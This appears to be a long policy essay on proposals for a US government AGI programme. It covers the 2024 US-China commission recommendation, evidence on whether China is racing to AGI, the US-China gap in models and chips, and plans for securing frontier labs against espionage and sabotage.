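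Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have been largely accurate so far. He expected models to outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving at about the same time, and on many tests they do. Models now work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is close to the first stage of his slower path, in which AI systems working as engineers speed up research without replacing human researchers. Neither fully automated research nor an intelligence explosion has arrived, but he did not expect them before 2027.

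Aschenbrenner's political forecast is behind his technical one. The leading labs are still separate companies that compete fiercely, and Congress has not appropriated trillions of dollars for a joint effort. By his dates, The Project could still begin as late as the end of 2028. But he expected the government to move once AI became impressive and frightening enough, and although AI has become much more impressive since 2024, nothing like the merger he described has happened.

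## The US-China commission's recommendation of November 2024

On 19 November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner forecast a government AGI project, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advised Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

Congress set up the USCC in 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. Party leaders in the House and Senate appoint its twelve members, who hold hearings, publish a report every autumn and recommend laws and administrative action. The commission cannot fund a programme or order an agency to start one, and Congress can ignore its recommendations.

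All twelve members voted to approve the report, according to the letter at the front of the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The AGI programme came first among the report's 32 recommendations and among the ten that the commissioners thought most important. But they voted on the report as a whole, which also dealt with duty-free parcels, Chinese batteries and Hong Kong, so some members may have been less keen on the AGI programme than the vote suggests.

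### What the commission asked for

The recommendation, which is less than 150 words long, calls for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It gives no date by which the United States should have AGI and no estimate of when China might. Aschenbrenner's forecasts may turn out wrong, but they include dates. A programme whose only stated goal is to be ahead of a rival has no deadline and no obvious point at which to stop.

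The commission seems to have meant "acquiring" in the government purchasing sense. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios in February 2025 that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies. He said that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also been contracts with industry. Companies such as DuPont did build and run the big wartime plants, but the government owned them and Groves decided what they made. The commission did not say whether the government would own the AGI, hold the model weights, or simply be the first customer. Kuiken said it had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

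The commission's definition of AGI is also unclear. It covers systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, which is close to the usual meaning, but the same sentence adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. A system that equalled the best physicists without outdoing them would meet only the first description. If Congress had adopted this wording, the programme's managers could have reached AGI in the ordinary sense and then built something much more powerful without asking for a new mandate.

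The commission also wanted Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time. With multiyear authority, an agency can commit to several years of purchases at once, and it usually owes the company a cancellation payment if Congress later stops the funding. Companies would want this assurance before building data centres for a single customer. But the yearly funding vote is one of the main ways Congress gets answers from agencies. Congress would know what it was paying for, unlike in the war, but cancelling would be more expensive.

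### How a DX rating would work

The commission's other specific request was that the secretary of defense give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require American companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other business. The Pentagon later threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic.

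The Commerce Department runs this system for industrial goods, with two ratings, DO and DX. A supplier must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then unrated ones. Most rated defence orders are DO. The Pentagon keeps DX for a short list of programmes that its secretary or deputy secretary has approved. In 2007, for example, Robert Gates gave a DX rating to the armoured vehicles that protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs.

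Suppose a city's electricity company has ordered a large transformer for delivery in June, to connect a new hospital and several thousand homes. A contractor building a data centre for the AGI programme then places a DX-rated order for a similar transformer, also for June. If the factory can finish only one by then, it must build the contractor's first. It must also pass the rating to its suppliers, so the contractor's order moves to the front of the queue for electrical steel as well. The electricity company generally cannot sue the factory over the delay, because the Act protects companies that comply with it. In 2024 buyers of large transformers often waited two years or more, so losing a place in the queue could be serious.

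Similarly, a university waiting for a thousand AI processors from an American supplier would lose its place to a DX customer. But Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, as the commission noted, and the Act does not bind companies abroad. The rating could redirect chips that an American company already had for sale, but it could not require the Taiwanese factories to make more.

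The commission's request was unusually broad, because a DX rating normally belongs to a particular programme and not to an "ecosystem". AI orders might take priority over most of the Pentagon's own orders, and a radar manufacturer with a DO rating could wait behind a data centre for parts. If every chip, server, cooling unit and transformer for AI had a DX rating, AI orders would mostly compete with one another. The commission did not discuss whose orders would be delayed. Under the Act, the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that there is no less disruptive way to meet the need.

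### What the commission left out

The case for the recommendation should be in the chapter it heads, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). More than twenty of the chapter's 67 pages, not counting endnotes, are about AI, but neither those pages nor the closing discussion of the findings' implications for the United States mentions AGI. They also do not mention alignment, loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system), or testing American models before their developers train them further or release them.

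The commission's report treats AI safety mainly as a subject of diplomacy. It describes China's part in the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and a closed meeting of Chinese and American officials in Geneva in May 2024, and complains that China would not commit to limits on military AI. The only safety testing that its AI pages describe in any detail is Chinese censorship. Chinese developers must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check that a model gives "safe" answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 questions that it will refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

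The commission also reported that experts in both countries worry that AI in military decision-making could lead to hasty decisions and speed up a crisis. It did not consider whether a race to AGI might have a similar effect on the people running it.

The commission also proposed no congressional oversight of the programme, although it would probably have been the most expensive item on the list. It asked for no reports, no inspector and no outside evaluators. The omission is hard to explain as habit, because several of the commission's other recommendations that year include reporting duties. It wanted the Commerce Department to tell congressional committees within 30 days whenever it licensed exports to blacklisted companies, and the director of national intelligence to brief Congress within 180 days on how well American agencies could detect Chinese preparations for war. It also wanted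 "ongoing oversight" of Chinese involvement in biotechnology companies.

The commission's recommendation included contracts and a priority rating, both ways to speed up development, but no safety measures. The commission did not propose abolishing any existing safety rule, and a commissioner could fairly reply that Congress would add safety measures when it wrote a bill.

The recommendation also contained nothing that would make the work secret, restrict what researchers could publish, or stop them from changing jobs. It did not mention protecting the model weights either. If Aschenbrenner was right about Chinese theft, a programme that made American labs faster without making them more secure would mostly speed up the work in both countries.

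### The evidence for a Chinese race

The commission had plenty of evidence that China's government wants to lead the world in AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to do so by 2030. One estimate put state-led investment in chips at more than $150 billion since 2014, and in May 2024 a government-backed fund raised another $47.5 billion. In 2023 officials set a target of increasing the country's computing power by half within two years. The Chinese military was buying AI for drones, surveillance and logistics, although the commission's best count was from 2020, when 119 of almost 2,000 contracts appeared to involve AI directly.

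A government that wanted better factories, a stronger army and its own supply of chips would do all of this, so none of it is evidence of a race to AGI in particular. The commission's own findings on who was ahead give little cause for alarm. It judged that the United States led in models, total computing power and advanced chips. It cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Engineers and industry insiders told the *New York Times* in February 2024 that Chinese generative AI was at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in April that the gap was at least two years. But the commission added that by June some analysts thought the best Chinese models had matched GPT-4 by some measures.

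A large lead could be a reason to sprint if the lead was likely to disappear and whoever reached AGI first would gain a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner argued at length that both conditions held. The commission wrote only that a country with a lead in key technologies would "tip the balance of power in its favor", and it said this about AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries together.

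The chapter drew on a USCC hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), held on 1 February 2024. Jacob Helberg, who later became the programme's most quoted advocate, co-chaired it. The testimony on AI from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covered Chinese investment, institutions and regulation, and what might hold the industry back. The chapter cites CSET researchers' finding that most of the Chinese state's investment funds fall short of their goals. It also quotes a RAND researcher's testimony that AI could make Chinese propaganda cheaper and more convincing. This evidence was useful, but it did not show that Beijing was trying to build AGI.

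On the day the report came out, Helberg nonetheless said that "China is racing towards AGI", as Tong reported for Reuters in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Helberg was then also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the Pentagon. He argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. As an example of what a partnership between government and industry might do, he gave faster permits for data centres, a much more modest step than a Manhattan Project.

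The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the same day that the commission had produced no evidence for Helberg's claim. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all in the recommendation to race for it. He read the 2017 plan as ordinary industrial policy. Its target of a one-trillion-yuan Chinese AI industry in 2030 was not far from what market forecasters expected in 2024. He compared the commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

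Lovely also pointed to technical mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, called OpenAI "a closed model", although OpenAI is a company, and wrote that generative models "transmit algorithms into text". These mistakes have no bearing on what China's leaders intend, but they suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI had checked the chapter, which is embarrassing for a body whose first recommendation was a crash programme in AI.

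Lovely was right on his main point, that the commission had not supported its claim. He later argued that its failure to find evidence was itself fairly convincing evidence that China was not racing. But the report cannot settle whether China was racing, because the chapter does not read as though the commission had searched hard for signs of a Chinese AGI programme. A plan from 2017 is also a poor guide to what Beijing wanted after ChatGPT. And the commission received classified briefings and can put what it learns from them in a classified annex, so the public report may have left out some of what its members knew.

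Kuiken's defence of the recommendation, in the interview with Axios, did not depend on secret evidence. He said he had told his fellow commissioners to "assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China was, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than anyone had thought. In January 2025, two months after the commission's report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. This surprised many people in Washington, which supported his argument.

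But an assumption like this is very hard to disprove. It implies that the United States should race even if its intelligence agencies find no Chinese AGI project, because they may have missed one. The Manhattan Project also continued after the threat that had justified it was gone. A government that starts a crash programme on an assumption therefore needs to make someone responsible for checking whether the assumption still holds, which the commission did not propose.

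Axios also asked about loss of control. Kuiken acknowledged "definitely risks along the way" and said that people would have to confront them, but he would still rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. This is a good answer to which government should control AGI, but it doesn't address the possibility that neither could. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, said the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to regulation, and that he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead. Both men treated safety as something to deal with during the programme, and neither said what the programme should do if a test went badly.

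### What became of the idea

Congress has not created the programme. In early 2025 the commissioners were still presenting their report to lawmakers and officials, and Axios expected work on specific bills to pick up once Congress had finished with the budget. Congress has since turned to other parts of the competition with China. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use them widely because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. The headings of its recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models are running where, and punishing the illicit copying of American models' abilities, but not a state AGI project.

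The commission did not publicly repeat the proposal a year later. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has 28 items, starting with a new agency to enforce sanctions and export controls. On AI, the commission wanted American companies to rent their most advanced chips to Chinese customers through the cloud instead of selling them, so that the United States could monitor their use and cut off access. It also wanted a task force on robots and other autonomous systems. One recommendation on "advanced technology competition" is in a classified annex and may or may not concern AGI.

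The 2025 recommendation most similar to the 2024 proposal is about quantum computing. The commission asked Congress to adopt a national goal called "Quantum First", to be reached by 2030. It wrote that it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build quantum computers that can break codes, and is probably hiding its most advanced work. This repeats Kuiken's argument about surprise, but this time the commission said explicitly that it was presuming. The quantum goal is also better designed than the AGI programme was, because it has a date, three fields in which to measure success (cryptography, drug discovery and materials science), and a proposed software institute that would support open-source work.

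On 18 November 2026 the commission published another 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), which summarises the new report, lists no AGI programme among the AI proposals. The commission now wants independent security assessments of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, before Americans use them in critical infrastructure, national security work or systems that hold sensitive personal data. Permission to use them would expire after a set period. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. Like the DX rating, this requirement addresses concern about scarce supplies, but it would hold back foreign customers rather than move American ones up the queue. The commission proposed no safety checks in 2024, and the new ones would apply to Chinese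 models but not American ones.

The idea faded even though its supporters remained on the commission. By the time of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), Schriver was chair and Kuiken vice chair. The commission has not formally withdrawn the 2024 recommendation, and its silence may mean little because it covers different subjects each year. But it does repeat some recommendations. In 2025 it reminded Congress that it had been asking for tighter screening of foreign investment since at least 2017.

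The commissioners' idea of how China might win seems to have changed. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from March, still cites the 2024 definition of AGI. But it argues that Chinese companies use cheap open models in manufacturing, the factories produce data that nobody else has, and the data make the next models better. It concludes that China could gain a lasting advantage in AI even if American export controls kept it from training the most powerful models. In August 2026 Kuiken told Reuters that the commission's most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). A contest over data and factories would go on for decades, and reaching AGI first would not necessarily settle it.

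## Evidence on whether China is racing to AGI

When Helberg said in November 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, he could have meant any of four things: that Chinese companies want to build it, that the Chinese government is running a crash programme to build it, that Chinese models are close behind American ones, or that China could take the lead. There is good evidence from 2025 and 2026 that several Chinese companies want AGI and that their models are less than a year behind. There is almost no evidence of a government crash programme, and China probably has too few advanced chips to take the lead in the next few years.

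### What Chinese companies want

Some of China's leading AI companies say they are trying to build AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution named DeepSeek and Alibaba as examples in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), his April testimony to a House committee. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, predicted that AI would soon match human abilities and said he was pessimistic about its effect on humanity. According to Reuters' *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity* (2025), he spoke at a conference the Chinese government organised, so the company was not hiding its expectations from officials.

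By late 2026 some Chinese companies were also talking about having AI improve itself, which might lead to an intelligence explosion. Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) includes both remarks in a survey of Chinese opinion in *Trump on superintelligence*, and has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If that is right, they have less reason to race than Aschenbrenner thought, because he argued that a decisive advantage would come from superintelligence.

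Chinese companies also have much less money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. On average, each of the four would spend about nine times as much a year as Alibaba.

A Chinese company could reach AGI without any decision by Beijing, just as American companies are trying to do without a decision by Washington. This is a reason to watch Chinese companies closely, but a weaker reason for an American state programme, since American companies already outspend them by a wide margin.

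### What the Chinese government is paying for

The government's targets are mostly about getting people and businesses to use AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" initiative, set out in August 2025 in *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the initiative's main numerical targets are for AI agents and new smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. A government trying to reach AGI first would be more likely to set targets for computing power or what its best model could do.

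In December 2026, a planning official quoted in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) still gave priority to AI for mining, aerial work and emergency response. China has also set up more than 30 national bases where companies can test AI in particular industries before using it widely.

Chan told Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who want AI to raise productivity across the economy. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise describes the Chinese government as preoccupied with control and adoption. An essay in *American Affairs* warns Americans not to assume that China is settling for second best, because its leaders may sincerely believe that spreading AI through the economy matters more than having the best model.

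The main evidence that China is racing to AGI is half a sentence in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026. A draft said that China would "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

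The plan may not refer to AGI, because the Chinese phrase, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". In a discussion of the online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one commenter pointed out that the phrase has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and argued for the more modest translation. Even if the phrase does mean AGI, "explore" is a weak verb for a crash programme. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, describes the reference as notable but interprets its brevity as a sign that Beijing is still concentrating on nearer-term applications.

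The Chinese government does help companies that want to build AGI. The House Committee on Homeland Security found that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with the support of state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. Some of this support must be going to AGI research, even if the officials who approved it had other aims. But subsidising the industry is different from directing it to pursue AGI above all else.

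Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, has argued that the race to AGI is largely a Western story. His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* criticises in particular the idea that the United States and China are racing for a decisive advantage, which he thinks is untrue but could become true if enough people act on it. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, wrote that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and doubted that current methods could produce it, and that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority. When Chinese models began to match Western ones in 2024, the government responded by promoting adoption even harder, and there was no sign of major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project.

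Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think American companies are racing mostly against each other and using China as a justification. The companies have cited Chinese competition when asking for more energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the example of the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Companies and investors can benefit from warning about China, which is a good reason to check their warnings but does not make them false.

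Some of Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's evidence is now dated. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this was Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI in particular, though she doubts that Chinese leaders worry about alignment in the way Western researchers do. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further and warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It is no longer safe to assume that people around the Chinese leadership regard AGI as remote. A government that takes AGI seriously might restrain its companies,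 or it might decide that it must build AGI first.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's central claim still holds, because nobody has produced public evidence of a Chinese crash programme for AGI. Beijing could be hiding one, as Kuiken's argument about surprise implies. But such a project would need enormous data centres, and analysts can estimate their size from satellite images. China could make a secret project harder to see by spreading it over many smaller sites, although this would make it less efficient.

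Chan calls China's drive for its own chip industry "Manhattan Project-like". The five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures", especially for semiconductors, Huawei coordinates a network of factories and toolmakers, and the government supports companies at nearly every step of production. Evidence of this effort is easy to find. Beijing tends to state priorities this high in its plans, and it has not described AGI as one.

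If China has no crash programme to build AGI, the case for an American one must depend on how good Chinese models are, or on the possibility that the Chinese government will decide to start one later.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many tests into a single index, found that the most capable model in the world was always American from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models were behind by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen months.

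The gap seems to have narrowed in 2026. Epoch's figures for the first months of the year show open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trailing closed models by an average of four months and eight index points. The leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months. They were probably improving faster than usual, so a four-month lag meant a larger gap in points than it would have a year earlier. The lag can therefore shrink in months while the gap in ability grows.

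Estimates also depend on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model in April 2026 with results suggesting it was about two months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the same model and put it about eight months behind.

CAISI assigns each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of the model solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has an even chance when θ equals δ. It then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. CAISI reports capability on a scale where every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which makes GPT-5.5's odds more than ten times as high.

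GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model scored nearly the same on published mathematics contests, and both got 96% on one. The gap was much wider on some tests that DeepSeek's own report did not include. GPT-5.5 scored 71% on a set of hacking challenges, while DeepSeek scored an estimated 32%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so its estimate is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's.

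Moonshot, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and many Americans concluded that the lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi beat the best American models at coding the parts of websites that users see. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the model-ranking site Arena, thought Chinese models might now be only two or three months behind. An unnamed Anthropic executive had said the same week that the company was six to twelve months ahead, according to Guancha's *中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Both had a stake in the answer, or at least in how people measure it, and neither estimate came with a method.

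The American and British governments then tested Kimi K3 together. It was the best open-weight model so far at exploiting software flaws, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it could not manage the hardest levels. In more general tests of hacking ability, Britain's AI Security Institute had found that earlier Chinese models matched closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*.

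The gap in hacking ability has probably shrunk further since. The House committee cites an American developer's report from September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier, and anyone can download Zhipu's model.

The most recent figures are from December. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a level an American model had reached 93 days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which uses a different scale from Epoch's. As of the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are probably three to eight months behind. Public benchmarks point to the lower end of that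 range, and CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, point to the upper end.

### Whether China has the chips to overtake

China is much further behind in computing power than in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an estimate from 6 November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre by that measure. Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which implies well over a million for Colossus 2. Epoch expects Horinger to grow to the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028, about 12% of Colossus 2's current capacity.

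Comparing single sites makes the national gap look larger than it is. Of the AI computing power installed since 2022, about 72% has gone to the United States and 10% to China, so China has roughly a seventh as much. The size of the largest site matters most for training one very large model, while the national total matters more for running many copies of a model at once, as a lab would have to do to automate its research.

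China will not soon close the gap in AI computing power with its own chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 that figure could fall to about 1% unless Huawei can get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China could supply that year, it would reach only about 11%. So far China's bigger problem has been making enough chips, whereas Aschenbrenner expected them to be adequate but expensive.

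Chinese labs have adapted to the shortage partly by designing models that need less computation, for example by activating only some of a model's parameters for each token. They also use chips that the United States did not intend them to have. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Trade records suggest that some of the smuggling goes through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

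Other Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which used to be a way round the export rules. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *The Business Times* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, one of China's best labs, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. If so, Moonshot depends heavily on hardware that the US government can cut off.

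Chinese labs also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab might open thousands of accounts with an American company, ask its model to solve programming problems, and train its own model on the answers. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation. The Next Web reported that the agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing it on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July.

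Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but the House committee says Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to do it, which is harder to defend as ordinary practice. The committee believes much of China's apparent progress rests on American models. Chan disagrees. He told Congress that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in the papers Chinese labs publish. Chan is probably closer to the truth, since turning another model's answers into a good new model takes considerable skill. Either way, distillation is much better for keeping up than for overtaking, because somebody else has to build the stronger model first.

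China's best chance of overtaking the United States is to make advanced chips in large numbers, which requires better tools. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very fine patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China. Chinese factories therefore have to print each fine layer in several passes on older machines, which spoils more chips and makes the rest more expensive. According to Chan, who cites Reuters, a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but commercial use is probably years away. China already has a large advantage in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American companies are struggling to find enough power for their data centres.

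The two halves of the case for urgency are therefore hard to reconcile. If AGI arrives by around 2028, China will still be severely short of chips. If it takes until the mid-2030s, China may have its own supply, but then there is no emergency now. Those who expect AGI soon can answer that China could steal an American model, but China would still need chips to run it, and would have far fewer than the United States for an intelligence explosion.

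### What a lead of a few months implies

People have cited both large and small U.S. leads as reasons to move fast. The commission called for a race in 2024 while reporting that the United States was ahead. Two years later, the House committee warned that the country could no longer assume a six-month lead in cybersecurity, and wanted it to build its own cheap open models.

Either a large or a small lead can also be an argument for caution. A country with a large lead can use some of that time for testing, as Aschenbrenner hoped The Project would. If the lead is small, the country cannot count on keeping dangerous abilities to itself, so it has more reason to want its rival's models to be safe. Chan, who believes the gap is only several months, recommends common safety protocols and channels for sharing information about suspicious use. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks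 China's leaders have become more interested in safety because their models are approaching the frontier.

The size of the American lead means little without knowing whether a few months would be decisive and whether going faster would lengthen the lead. Whether a few months would be decisive depends on how an intelligence explosion would unfold, if one happens. The evidence so far on whether going faster would help is discouraging for supporters of a crash programme, because American companies have spent far more than Chinese ones and their lead in months has still shrunk. Distillation may be part of the reason, since Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of publicly available American models, and stronger models provide better training data.

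Chip controls and better detection of distillation could lengthen the lead without requiring American developers to hurry. But Chan believes that export controls, while slowing Chinese AI for now, have pushed Beijing into building a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. Relaxing the controls may also be easier than replacing them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029.

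## Plans for how a government AGI project would be run

The US-China commission did not say who would guard its AGI system or who could stop a training run. Several authors have tried to fill in these details, but they disagree about how secret a state project should be, and some doubt that the government should have a single project.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the longest plan. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals, former state hackers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured an AI data centre with former special forces operators, who looked for ways to attack it. The Harrises redacted many passages and kept most interviewees anonymous, so readers cannot check some of the most important claims.

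### Weak security at labs and data centres

Harris and Harris argue that the United States has no real lead in AI until it secures its labs. Unlike American intelligence agencies, Chinese agencies are free to spy on American companies. The Chinese government may therefore know more than the US government about OpenAI's latest work, and the Chinese military could obtain an American advance before the Pentagon does.

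A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws in the company's systems. One could give users access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off the servers unnoticed. He said managers knew about both for months and did nothing. Algorithms are even harder to protect than weights. Researchers at several labs believed that a single good idea could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

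Harris and Harris conclude that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab, and that the government should assume China knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets. That assumption is sensible for planning, but the claim of fact goes beyond the evidence they can show, which consists mostly of unnamed officials' judgments and a few public cases, such as the theft of AI trade secrets from Google. Chinese labs are several months behind, a larger gap than one might expect if they had every American secret, although their shortage of chips could explain it.

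The data centres were also vulnerable to sabotage. One of the special forces operators estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a $2 billion facility, and the facility's head of security thought repairs would take six months to a year. Harris and Harris withheld the method, but they say fixing the vulnerability would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Sabotage can also make the weights easier to steal, because if an attacker disables a secure site, the project has to stop work or move to a less secure one.

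Supply chains would take longer to secure. Every AI server has a chip called a baseboard management controller, which monitors temperature and power and keeps running when the server is off. Anyone who controls this chip has deep access to the machine. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the world's supply, and Harris and Harris expect Chinese intelligence to target the company. Most transformer substations contain Chinese parts, and some data-centre components have no supplier outside China. Moving this production to the United States or its allies would take years.

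Better security would also take longer than an emergency might allow. RAND, a research organisation, has proposed a scale on which level 5 means protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states. An expert who works with the labs thought even level 4 would take them 18 months to two years. Level 5 would almost certainly require new buildings, partly because spies can reconstruct information from the electromagnetic signals, sounds and vibrations that computers give off. Harris and Harris watched hackers work out the structure of a small AI model from its hardware's power use alone. Defending against this requires space between the servers and the outer walls, which builders cannot easily add later.

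They therefore want construction to start before anyone has decided whether to have a national project. If superintelligence turns out to be decades away, they argue, the money will not have been wasted, because there is already plenty of demand for chips and power. That demand would cover the chips and the power plants, but few ordinary customers would pay for a building secured against the world's best spies.

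### Secrecy, vetting and attacks on rivals

A superintelligence project could not be kept secret the way the Manhattan Project was. Everyone the Harrises consulted agreed that China would notice a project using so much electricity. The government could still hide the project's methods, and the Harrises would put the researchers in remote places, far from cities where foreign agents can listen in unnoticed. Vetting would cover the researchers' families and travel. Security staff would continuously monitor the researchers' communications and could demand their phones and laptops.

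These measures would affect researchers with ties to China most. A senior researcher at one leading lab said that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. According to former intelligence officers, Beijing pressures people of Chinese descent, including American citizens, by threatening their relatives' careers, medical care or freedom. Harris and Harris acknowledge that vetting would face constitutional obstacles and make the project lose some of its best people. They propose expanding a scheme that lets national laboratories employ foreigners. But they also want an executive order that would let labs dismiss people over background checks without being sued for wrongful termination, and they don't explain how to keep such checks from discriminating by ancestry.

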